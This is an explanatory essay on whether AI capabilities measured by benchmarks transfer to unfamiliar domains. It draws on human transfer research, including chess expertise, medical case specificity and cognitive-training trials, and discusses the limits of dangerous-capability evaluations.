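# How far measured AI capabilities transfer to unfamiliar problem domains

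## What does it mean for an ability to transfer to an unfamiliar domain?

Transfer is the effect of learning or skill in one task on performance in another. Psychologists have studied it in people since the early twentieth century, largely to find out whether schooling prepares pupils for anything beyond school. Developers and governments now face a similar problem with AI systems, because they can test a system on only a small part of what users will ask it to do.

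Suppose a company's new language model, a program that produces text and can operate other software, has passed a hard programming test. It found and repaired most of the faults in a set of large software projects, and automatic checks confirmed the repairs. A safety reviewer who has only the score from this test must now judge whether the model could also plan a laboratory project, such as getting bacteria to produce a particular enzyme. That would mean choosing a method, ordering materials, scheduling several weeks of work and deciding what to do when a step fails.

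A domain is a family of problems that share knowledge, methods and materials, so programming and laboratory biology are different domains. Near transfer is transfer to a closely related task. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) give the example of driving a different model of car. Far transfer is transfer to a task that has little in common with the one learned, and their example is mathematics and Latin. The reviewer's problem looks like far transfer, but how far depends on what one compares.

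### Shared elements

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the doctrine of "formal discipline", which held that studying hard subjects such as Latin strengthens attention and reasoning in general. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles at least a thousand times and learned the true area after each guess. The psychologists then tested them on the areas of various shapes. All but one person improved more on shapes similar to the ones they had practised on than on other shapes.

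Skill was uneven even within the practised task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres but only 3.1 for areas of 42. The person made ten guesses at each size, so a single jump like that could be luck. But in four of the six sets of records that Thorndike and Woodworth examined, the jumps were too many and too large to be chance.

They concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the two tasks contain identical elements. For example, a person who remembers what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle with it, and someone who has noticed that they tend to guess too low can correct for this whatever the shape.

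For decades the theory was hard to test because nobody had a good way to list the elements of a task. The National Research Council's survey *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a later study in which the psychologists Singley and Anderson taught students several text editors one after another. The number of procedural steps that two editors shared predicted how much time students saved in learning the later one, and the savings were large even when the editors looked very different. A shared element can also be a principle. In an experiment that Charles Judd reported in 1908, two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target under 12 inches of water, and one group also heard an explanation of how water bends light. Both groups did equally well at 12 inches. When the experimenters changed the depth to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better.

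People can also fail to use an element that two problems share. Gick and Holyoak gave college students a story about a general who splits an army into small groups that converge on a fortress by separate roads. They then asked how a doctor might destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the tissue in their path. As in the story, the solution is to send weak rays at the tumour from several directions. Few students found it unaided, but over 90 percent did once the experimenters told them to use the story. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides transfer into recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it and applying it. A wrong answer alone does not show which of these steps a student failed at.

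The two tasks in the reviewer's case share some elements. Both require breaking a goal into steps, noticing which steps depend on which, and tracing a failure to its cause. They do not share the facts about cells and reagents. Feedback also differs, since faulty software often produces an error message within seconds, while a culture that fails to grow may leave no clue for days. The shared-elements theory gives the reviewer things to look for, but the reviewer can't use it to compute the answer because nobody has a list of the elements that make up a language model's skill at programming.

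### Describing the distance

A century after Thorndike and Woodworth, psychologists were still arguing about whether far transfer happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci blamed the stalemate on comparisons of "apples and oranges", because researchers used the same words for different kinds of distance. They proposed nine dimensions for describing any case of transfer, three for the content of what someone learns and six for the context in which they learn and later use it.

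The same case of transfer can be near on one dimension and far on another. *Transfer* gives the example of a student who takes a genetics course and then, over the winter holiday, discusses with a relative how likely the relative's child is to have brown eyes. The knowledge is closely related and the course is recent, so the transfer is near in those respects. It is far in setting and format, because the student has moved from a classroom to a family gathering and from an exam paper to a conversation.

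The table applies the six context dimensions to the reviewer's case, with the programming test in the place of the lesson.

| Dimension | Programming test | Laboratory project | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Programming languages, software design | Cell biology, reagents, equipment | Far, apart from general planning |
| Place | An isolated computer | A laboratory the model knows only through reports and instruments | Far |
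| Time since learning | Some months after training ended | About the same | Near |
| Purpose | Passing automatic checks | Making an enzyme that somebody needs | Far |
| Social setting | The model works alone | Staff carry out the plan, question it and make mistakes | Fairly far |
| Format | Text and code | Text for the plan; later, photographs and readings | Near at first, then farther |

The content dimensions are harder to fill in because they depend on what the model learned. One is the kind of skill. A general habit, such as changing one thing at a time when looking for a fault, could help in a laboratory, but remembered repairs for popular software could not. Another is the change in performance being measured. The programming test is scored on whether the final result is correct, while a laboratory manager would also care about cost and wasted weeks. A third is the demand on memory.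 The test gives the model the whole software project, but a planner has to recall without prompting that some enzymes lose their activity when warm. According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training, Barnett and Ceci thought transfer most likely when the learner applies a deep general principle to a specific task, when the two tasks make similar demands and when the new task requires little recall. The reviewer's case may meet the first condition but not the other two.

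Barnett and Ceci designed their scheme for people, and it fits AI models imperfectly. A model's stored knowledge doesn't fade as a student's does over the summer, though it can go out of date. The scheme also has no separate dimension for task length, which could matter a good deal when one task takes an afternoon and the other takes a month.

A more serious difficulty is that the distances are matters of judgement. *Transfer* compares two experiments on whether quizzes help students apply what they have read. In one, students applied what they had read about bat wings to a new design of aeroplane. In the other, they failed to transfer what they had learned from one idea to another in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The review counts bats to aeroplanes as the nearer transfer. That is reasonable if the wings share a principle and the two textbook ideas do not, but the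 review made this judgement after the results were known, and the safety reviewer has to make hers beforehand. Barnett and Ceci themselves called estimating a single effect size for far transfer misguided. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, and many important conditions that nobody had tested.

Researchers have begun to apply the scheme to AI. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026), a theoretical framework for testing text-based systems, would grade transfer from near to far and record how steeply performance falls as the distance grows.

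### What a language model has already seen

Judging how far a domain is from what a language model has learned requires knowing roughly how the model was trained. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of each passage in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores attempts by checking the answers automatically,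 as can be done for mathematics and programming.

The reviewer's case is harder to interpret because the pretraining text almost certainly included laboratory manuals, biology papers and forum posts about failed experiments, as well as a great deal of code. If the model plans the enzyme project well, its success may come from the manuals and not at all from its programming skill. A teacher knows roughly which courses a student has taken, but outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. Even the developer, who can search for exact copies of a test question, will struggle to find every text that resembles it in substance.

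Inventing new problems only partly ensures that they are unfamiliar. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested whether language models could write proofs in a formal language that was new to them, so that they could not rely on stored knowledge. The paper acknowledges that the language has a standard design and closely resembles many that appeared in the models' pretraining data "in enormous quantities". All but the best three models scored below 80 percent, though several came close to full marks once the researchers corrected for procedural slips. The paper interprets many of the errors as failures of near transfer. Since a problem can use new notation but still have a familiar structure, anyone who calls it "unfamiliar" needs to specify in what respect.

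### Tests and what they stand for

The reviewer's programming test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The laboratory question is more likely to come up in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm. The skill needed to plan the production of a harmless enzyme could also help someone make a toxin. Such an evaluation is based on a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about, including the abilities the AI would need. Here it might describe a person with little training who relies on the AI to plan the work and explain each failure. Evaluators will not run the harmful project, so they use a proxy task, a safe or cheap task that stands in for the one that matters.

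Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that test scores can predict performance on similar questions. If a system answers 60 percent of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set correctly, a statistician can predict a similar score on further questions from that set. Real tasks do not come from the set, so the score is a less secure basis for predicting performance on them. A success proves that the system can do at least that much, but it remains unclear how far the ability transfers to other contexts.

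### Three questions that need different evidence

People who ask whether an AI's ability "transfers" may be asking whether systems that are good in one domain are usually good in another, whether training in one domain improves performance in another, or whether a system can quickly learn a domain that is new to it. These questions need different kinds of evidence and can have different answers.

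Testing whether AI systems that program well also plan laboratory work well requires measuring both abilities in many systems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a similar test. The researchers had a judge compare transcripts of models' work in one domain, then used the verdicts to predict the models' measured capability in another. Transcripts of agentic work, in which a model acts step by step with tools, predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. Mathematics transcripts predicted coding ability poorly, with 18 times the error of coding transcripts. The findings are mildly encouraging for a reviewer who has a programming result, but the study's science domain was not agentic, and scoring well in it is quite different from running a project for weeks.

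Evidence of this sort shows which abilities go together in existing systems, but not why. The pattern may not hold if a developer builds the next model differently, for example with far more training on code. In people, too, a correlation between abilities doesn't show that training one improves the other. Chess players score higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but Sala and Gobet concluded from their meta-analyses that chess lessons do little to improve children's cognitive ability.

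The cleanest way to test whether training in one domain improves performance in another is to start with two copies of the same model, train one on programming, for example, and compare their laboratory plans before and after. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) suggests that the effect of training can be fragile. It trained small models on grid puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and then tested them on the same families of puzzle at a different size. After training on small grids, one model scored 68.5 percent on small grids and 24.3 percent on large ones. After training on large grids, its score dropped much less between sizes, from 65 percent on large grids to 51.4 percent on small ones. These figures measure how much performance falls when the grid size changes. Measuring how much the training improved performance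 on the untrained size would also require the score of a model without that training.

Conventional tests are worst at answering the remaining question, which is how quickly people learn in the new domain. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz objected that most transfer experiments test people in isolation, with no books, no colleagues and no chance to try something and revise it. They proposed measuring "preparation for future learning" instead. In one of their studies, fifth graders and college students drew up plans to save the bald eagle from extinction, a subject neither group had studied. Both groups' plans were poor. But when the researchers asked what the students would want to find out, the children asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked about ecosystems, predators and which specialists a recovery effort would need. The study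 recorded these questions but not any later learning, so we can only presume that the college students would have learned faster. The text-editor experiments offer firmer support, since the National Research Council notes that students showed much more transfer on their second day with a new editor than on their first.

A language model can also learn during a task. Its weights normally stay fixed after training, but it can draw on instructions, documents and the results of its own attempts, which researchers call in-context learning. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might acquire the missing skill this way, so a poor score on a closed test offers little reassurance. To measure this in the enzyme project, a tester would have to give the model the manuals, show it the results of its first plans, and record how quickly its later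 plans improved.

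## How narrow is the skill of human experts?

The safety reviewer might judge the programming model as she would a job applicant, and expect someone very good at one difficult thing to be good at others. Psychologists have tested how far this expectation holds for people, mainly in chess, where ratings measure skill precisely, and in medicine, where licensing bodies need to know whether a doctor who diagnoses one patient correctly will do the same for the next.

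### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weaker chess players think and found surprisingly few differences. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead, but they spent their time on good moves while weaker players spent much of theirs on bad ones. The groups differed much more on a memory test. De Groot gave players about five seconds to look at a position from a game they did not know, then asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares, and weaker players did far worse.

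Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. They left some positions from published games intact and scrambled others by moving the pieces to random squares. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory, with no time limit. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after one look.

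| Position | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24 to 26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| End game, 12 to 15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Scrambled middle game | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master remembered four times as many pieces as the beginner from real middle games, but slightly fewer than the beginner from scrambled boards, so his advantage could not have come from a better general memory. The figures for scrambled boards are estimates that Gobet and Simon later read off a graph for their paper *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996).

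Because people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees familiar groups of pieces as single items, called chunks, much as a reader sees a word rather than a string of letters. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they filmed players copying a position that stayed in view. The players would glance at the board, place a few pieces and glance again. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds. Chase and Simon then applied this two-second limit to the memory test, counting pieces placed in quick succession as one chunk and treating a longer pause as a boundary.

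Pieces in the same chunk tended to defend one another, stand on neighbouring squares and share a colour. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three common kinds: pawn chains, the defensive arrangement around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. In middle games, his first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.4 for the beginner.

The master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle game and the beginner 5.3. If everyone has room for the same number of items, the master should have recalled larger chunks but no more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that he might be organising chunks into larger structures, or using his general knowledge of chess to work out where some pieces ought to be. Gobet and Simon later proposed that masters also store templates, each made up of about a dozen pieces from a familiar type of position, with slots for the details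 that vary.

### How specific the patterns are

Simon and his colleagues estimated that a chess master stores about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words that a college-educated person knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that this was far too high, because a master could store a pattern once and recognise it in either colour and anywhere on the board. If Holding is right, a master's knowledge is more abstract and would transfer to many more situations.

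Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested how well 25 chess players recalled ordinary positions and mirror images of others. A mirror image preserves which pieces attack and defend which, and almost always who is winning. Swapping left and right lowered masters' recall from 77 to 63 percent and club players' from 35 to 28 percent, while exchanging White's side of the board for Black's made no reliable difference. A computer simulation that stored every pattern with its exact location showed a drop of about the same size as the players' after the left-right swap.

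Chess masters therefore seem to know particular pieces on particular squares, and they lose part of their advantage when a position looks different but has the same logic. They keep most of it, since they still recalled far more of a mirrored board than of a scrambled one. Gobet and Simon also pointed out that many specific patterns could prompt the same general plan, such as an attack on the king. A memory test cannot measure how abstract those plans are.

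### The small advantage on scrambled boards

Stronger chess players keep some of their advantage when the positions are scrambled, although textbooks reported for more than twenty years that experts lose it entirely when the material is random. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments with scrambled positions and found that the strongest group of players had outscored the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would come out ahead in 12 or more of the 13 less than once in 500 times. The one exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which included only one master. Most of the other experiments had too few players to detect a small difference individually.

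The advantage on scrambled boards is small. The Elo scale rates chess players by their results, and a master is about 400 points above a good club player. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece from a scrambled board and about five more from a real position. Gobet and Simon checked whether strong players guessed more and found no sign of it. They thought the most likely explanation was that random arrangements sometimes contain familiar patterns by chance, and that masters notice more of these because they know more patterns. Their simulation also recalled more of the scrambled boards as its store of chunks grew.

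The later finding is compatible with the chunking theory, but it shows that the master's advantage shrinks as familiar material becomes scarcer, rather than vanishing at a fixed boundary. This is roughly what Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict. However, scrambled boards still use chess pieces, so they don't test whether the advantage extends beyond chess. When three Soviet psychologists tested leading masters in the 1920s, the masters outperformed other people on tests that used chess material but not on unrelated ones.

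The same small advantage appears in other fields. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reviews 55 experiments, including ones in which programmers tried to remember a program whose lines were in random order. Experts remembered more than novices in 49 of them. Across the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.29 when Sala and Gobet corrected for small studies with weak results that had probably gone unpublished.

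One study suggests that creativity, like memory, can be specific to a field. *Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) compared 115 experts in mathematics with 109 novices of the same age, gender and level of education. The experts remembered structured mathematical material better and were more creative in mathematics, but the two groups did equally well on tests of general creativity.

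### One patient and the next

Medical researchers at first expected diagnosis to be a general skill. At Michigan State University, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka looked for methods of diagnosis that would work for any disease. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018) traces their approach to the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Newell and Simon had tried to describe human problem-solving without reference to the content of the problem, and Simon later studied chess with Chase.

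*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes how two teams studied diagnosis. In the first study, experienced doctors and students at several levels interviewed people trained to play patients and said aloud what they were thinking. The second team, at McMaster University in Canada, filmed similar interviews and asked the doctors afterwards to recall their thoughts. Both teams found that within a few minutes doctors had several possible diagnoses in mind and began to gather information for or against each. Students did the same. Experts thought of better diagnoses than students did, but not more of them, and no sooner. The accuracy of these early ideas strongly predicted the final diagnosis.

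A doctor's success on one problem was a poor predictor of success on another. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka reported in 1978 that the correlations were typically between 0.1 and 0.3, which means that performance on two problems had 1 to 9 percent of its variation in common (the square of the correlation). Elstein called this content specificity, and medical educators now usually call it case specificity. The team had to accept that success depended on how much a doctor knew about the kind of problem at hand.

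Researchers then tried the chess memory test on doctors, expecting experts to remember more of a patient's details. Norman counts far more studies that failed to find this advantage than studies that found it. A good doctor may need only a few facts about a patient and can forget the rest, whereas every piece on a chessboard can matter. Kidney medicine, where diagnosis depends on complicated relationships among laboratory results, was a partial exception. Doctors' expertise depends heavily on knowledge, as chess masters' does, but researchers mostly can't detect it with the memory test that works in chess.

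### What case specificity did to examinations

These correlations were a problem for examiners because many medical examinations included long simulated cases, in which candidates chose among dozens of possible tests and treatments. In one American specialist examination, candidates could complete fewer than three cases an hour. If performance on one case predicts so little about performance on others, a doctor's result depends largely on which cases come up.

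Suppose that scores on any two cases correlate at 0.2. A standard result in test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, then gives the correlation between two separate examinations of *k* cases each:

0.2*k* / (1 + 0.2(*k* − 1))

The correlation between two examinations is 0.5 when each has four cases and 0.8 when each has 16. It rises because a doctor's lucky and unlucky cases tend to cancel out. But the correlation between a 16-case examination and any single further case is still only 0.4. A long examination can therefore rank doctors reliably but predict poorly how one of them will handle the next patient. The same arithmetic applies to any score averaged over many loosely related tasks.

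According to the Medical Council of Canada's *CDM Guidelines* (2012), Canada's national medical licensing examination replaced long cases in 1992 with "key features" problems, a format based on case specificity. *How to write short cases for assessing problem solving skills* describes the general approach as using a large number of short cases, each with a few questions about essential decisions. Maastricht University in the Netherlands also adopted this approach.

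Teaching changed more slowly. Howard Barrows, a neurologist at McMaster, believed that students could learn clinical reasoning as a skill largely separate from medical knowledge, and McMaster reorganised its course around this idea from 1977. Servant-Miklos reports that the school abandoned the approach in 1993, after many of its students failed the national examination. The episode is weak evidence about reasoning skills, because the students may have failed because they learned too little medicine.

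### Specific knowledge or noisy measurement?

Two cases can also correlate weakly because each measures ability badly. Candidates may misread a question because they are tired, or guess the right answer by luck. Suppose candidates' scores on two equivalent versions of the same case would correlate at only 0.5. If two different cases, each this unreliable, correlated at 0.2, the correlation between the underlying abilities would be 0.4. Doctors' skill would still vary a good deal from case to case, but much less than if the underlying correlation were 0.2.

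Examinations with live encounters add further noise. *Assessing the growth in clinical skills using a progress clinical skills examination* (2020) acknowledges that the people playing patients differ in how they act the part and fill in the scoring checklist, and that teachers differ in how they mark written answers. The researchers could not measure these effects separately because they had hundreds of students to examine in a few weeks. In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus ask whether the phenomenon is real or an artefact of measurement. They note that psychologists have used measurement error in tests of clinical skill to draw conclusions about how doctors reason, which is risky if that error reveals nothing about reasoning.

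Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) looked for the source of the inconsistency by analysing examinations with several questions per case. About 80 percent of the error variance, the part of the variation that makes scores unreliable, came from differences among questions within the same case, so students were inconsistent even about a single patient. If the inconsistency had come from knowing some diseases and not others, a student who understood a case should have done well on most of its questions. For a fixed amount of testing, two or three questions per case gave the most reliable scores. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (2022), a Korean study of examinations with simulated patients, likewise attributed at most 2 percent of the variation in scores to cases and most of it to the questions within them.

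The analysis leaves open whether case specificity is real, because when each student answers each question only once, nobody can distinguish a student who lacks one particular piece of knowledge from one who made a slip. Medical knowledge may be even more fragmented than Elstein thought, or individual questions may be very noisy, and probably both are true. The early correlations are a poor measure of how narrow doctors' skill is, but the finding that good and poor doctors follow much the same procedure does not depend on them.

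### Experts who adapt

Some experts cope well when their routine fails. Norman describes research in which experienced doctors explaining ordinary cases mentioned less basic science than relative novices did. He compares this to remembering the answer to 14 times 14 instead of working it out. But on very difficult kidney cases, specialists drew on far more basic science than novices and were much more successful. They evidently still knew the principles and used them when recognition was not enough.

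In 1986, the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki called people with this kind of skill routine experts. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately but have few ways to adapt when conditions change. Adaptive experts understand why a procedure works and can alter it or invent a new one. For instance, a cook who knows what each ingredient does, rather than only the recipe, can replace a missing one. Hatano and Inagaki thought that people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varied, if they could experiment without serious consequences for mistakes, and if the people around them valued understanding.

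The idea corrects a simple reading of the chess studies, in which expertise is just a large store of patterns. But its examples show only modest transfer, because the adaptive cook and the kidney specialists approach new problems through deep knowledge of the same domain, whether cooking or kidney disease.

Skills are harder to transfer to more distant fields. In a 1983 study, James Voss and colleagues asked chemistry professors and specialists on the Soviet Union how to raise the country's poor farm output. The chemists were accomplished scientists, but their answers resembled those of students. Christian Schunn and John Anderson found more transfer in 1999, when they asked psychologists to design experiments on memory. Researchers from other branches of psychology shared many good habits with the memory specialists that undergraduates often lacked, such as using results to judge between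 theories, but the specialists still designed better experiments. Since all the researchers were psychologists, the study shows that research skills can transfer between neighbouring fields, but it did not test more distant ones.

Outsiders sometimes even have an advantage. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had opened to anyone through an online contest, and found that solvers were more likely to win when the problem lay farther from their own field. But companies had reason to post problems their own specialists had failed to solve, and scientists chose which ones to attempt, presumably those for which they had an idea. A winner might have recognised that a standard method from one field would work in another. That is an impressive transfer of specialised knowledge, but it does not show that a chemist picked at random would do well on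 a biologist's problem.

### Intelligence and chess skill

Expertise may involve more than stored patterns, because chess skill is related to general cognitive ability. In 1996 Gobet and Simon wrote that the few relevant studies had found no difference in general cognitive ability between chess players and other people, and no correlation between ability and chess skill. Larger bodies of evidence have since overturned both statements. Sala and Gobet's 2017 review of far transfer put chess players half a standard deviation above non-players in overall cognitive ability. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average player does better than about 69 percent of non-players.

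Among chess players, too, the more skilled tend to score higher on tests of solving new problems, speed at simple mental operations, short-term and working memory, and acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. The correlations are modest, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in the meta-analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues (2016). Intelligence gives a player some advantage, but most of the difference between players comes from other things, including practice. Since chess lessons do little for children's general ability, Sala and Gobet favour the explanation that more intelligent people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

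Intelligence could also matter by helping people learn faster, which studies of experts tend not to measure. A fast learner might become a strong chess player or a good doctor, depending on which they practiced for years, and still be a beginner at the other. Neither the five-second memory test nor the diagnostic cases measured learning speed, so both would make such a person's skill look narrow.

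Comparing experts with novices can also hide general reasoning because both groups use it. Elstein's students and experienced doctors all formed possible diagnoses and tested them against the evidence. Because everyone used this method, it could not explain why some did better, even if they all needed it. The comparison would also miss a shared ability to read, follow an argument or notice a contradiction. The studies establish that detailed knowledge separates experts from other capable people, but not how much they all relied on general reasoning.

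Human experts are also narrow partly because they have limited time to learn. Simon and Chase estimated that reaching a high level in chess takes about ten years of intense practice, so few people can do the equivalent in more than one or two fields. A language model that learns from the writing of thousands of fields at once does not face that limit, so the number of fields a person can master is a poor guide to how many a model can. How much the model depends on familiar material is a separate question that only tests of models can settle.

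## Does training the mind on one task improve performance on unrelated ones?

Skill in chess or medicine may stay narrow because each is a particular subject. Some psychologists have tried to train something more general, usually working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. People rely on it when they add up a bill in their heads. *Far Transfer* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) puts the correlation between working memory and intelligence at about 0.7. If a good working memory is part of what makes people intelligent, exercising it might improve their reasoning about everything.

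### Working-memory training

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and three colleagues reported that training on one task improved performance on unrelated ones. Their volunteers practised a task called the dual n-back. Every three seconds a square appeared on a screen while a voice spoke a letter, and the volunteer had to respond if either the square's position or the letter matched the one *n* steps earlier. When *n* is 2, for example, a volunteer who hears K, T, K should respond to the second K. The program increased *n* as the volunteer improved. Volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8 to 19 days.

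Volunteers who trained their working memory took a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge, before and after the training. The test showed grids of abstract patterns with one pattern missing. The trained volunteers improved more than people who did nothing between the two tests, and more training brought larger gains. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) acknowledged that earlier attempts at cognitive training had produced little transfer, and presented its result as an exception.

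Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, found several weaknesses in the experiment. It combined four smaller experiments that used different tests and time limits. Some had only seven or eight people in a group, and two showed no transfer to the reasoning test.

Redick and colleagues then ran their own trial, published in 2013. Twenty-four young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back training. Another 29 spent as long on a visual search task, finding a letter F among similar shapes and saying which way it faced. This task also became harder as people improved, but earlier research had found that performance on it has little to do with working memory. A third group of 20 did no training. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, multitasking, working memory, knowledge and speed.

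Both trained groups became much better at their own task, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. The trial was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, though it could have missed a small one.

Ten of the 23 dual n-back players who answered nevertheless said the study had changed how they carried out their daily activities, compared with five of the 49 people in the other two groups. One player wrote, "My ability to multitask has improved," although the multitasking tests had shown no such effect.

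Other trials also failed to find transfer. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) found that people kept their gains on the trained task for six months but did not improve on other tests. In *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (2016), Lawlor-Savage and Goghari trained adults aged 30 to 60 for five weeks and found no benefit over practice at a speed task. In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (2019), Aksayli, Sala and Gobet combined 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial programme used in schools and clinics, and found that its effect on tasks unlike the trained ones was close to zero.

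### Brain games, chess and music

Adrian Owen and colleagues ran a much larger trial in 2010 with viewers of a BBC science programme. More than 11,000 adults took part online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning games, another practised games of memory, attention and arithmetic, and a third looked up answers to obscure questions. Players improved at their games but gained almost nothing on other tests. On a test of recalling numbers, people who had practised memory games remembered an extra three hundredths of a digit, while those who had looked up answers remembered an extra two tenths. Volunteers could train for as little as ten minutes three times a week, so the trial does not rule out benefits from more demanding training.

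In 2016 John Jerrim and colleagues reported a trial of chess lessons in 100 English primary schools, with about 4,000 pupils aged nine and ten. Half the schools, chosen at random, gave their pupils 30 hours of lessons over a year. A year after the lessons ended, these pupils did no better than the others in national tests of mathematics, reading or science. The other schools had carried on as usual, which tends to favour the programme being tested. However, the tests could have missed a benefit that faded within a few months.

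The evidence for music lessons looked better at first. Glenn Schellenberg randomly assigned 144 six-year-olds to keyboard lessons, singing lessons, drama lessons or no lessons for a school year. In 2004 he reported that IQ scores had risen by 7.0 points in the music groups and 4.3 points in the other groups. The drama lessons helped control for the novelty and enjoyment of taking lessons.

Later research has mostly not supported the finding that practising music raises intelligence. Miriam Mosing and colleagues studied more than 10,000 Swedish twins. People who had practised music more tended to be more intelligent, but among identical twins, the one who had practised more was no more intelligent than the other. Genes and family background therefore seem to explain why musicians score well.

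### Why the control group matters

People usually do better on a test the second time they take it, so a trial needs a control group that takes the same tests without the training. A passive control group does nothing between the tests. This accounts for practice at the test itself but not for the other effects of joining a trial, such as expecting to improve, trying harder or enjoying something new. An active control group does another demanding activity that participants expect to help them just as much. That activity should lack only the component that is supposed to work, as the visual search task did in the trial by Redick and colleagues.

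Some control activities are too undemanding to provide a fair comparison with training. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) discuss a laboratory in Padua that tested a working-memory programme for older people in more than ten studies and nearly always found sizeable benefits, even on tasks very different from the training. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives. When another study compared the same programme with a demanding search task, the benefits on those very different tasks disappeared.

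In their meta-analyses of training in children, which pool the results of many studies, Sala and Gobet compared the two kinds of control group. Music lessons appeared to raise cognitive and school performance by 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive controls, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, but by only 0.03 compared with active controls. The apparent gain from working-memory training was 0.18 compared with passive controls and 0.05 compared with active ones.

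The same working-memory training improved performance on other memory tests (near transfer) by 0.46 standard deviations against passive controls and 0.44 against active ones, but its benefit on unrelated tasks (far transfer) did not persist against active controls. The similar near-transfer results suggest that the far-transfer benefit didn't disappear merely because the control activity was itself good for the mind.

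In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined the results of other meta-analyses, a method called second-order meta-analysis, to cover 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. They also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. This bias can matter a lot in a field of small studies. A typical group had about 20 members, so an experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group.

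The table gives their estimates of far transfer in standard deviations. Exergames combine mental games with physical exercise.

| Programme | All studies | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias | Samples with active controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 27 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 16 |
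| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 25 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 18 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 8 |

The average falls from 0.12 in the first column of results to zero in the third, and the differences between programmes are no larger than expected by chance. For action video games, the choice of control group makes little difference, and the fall is due entirely to the correction for publication bias.

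The correction is open to criticism because, when no method gave clear evidence of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally used the estimate closest to zero. This makes the results in the third column look more consistently close to zero than the data support. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this choice, at least for working memory, where the average effect with active controls was only 0.03 before any correction.

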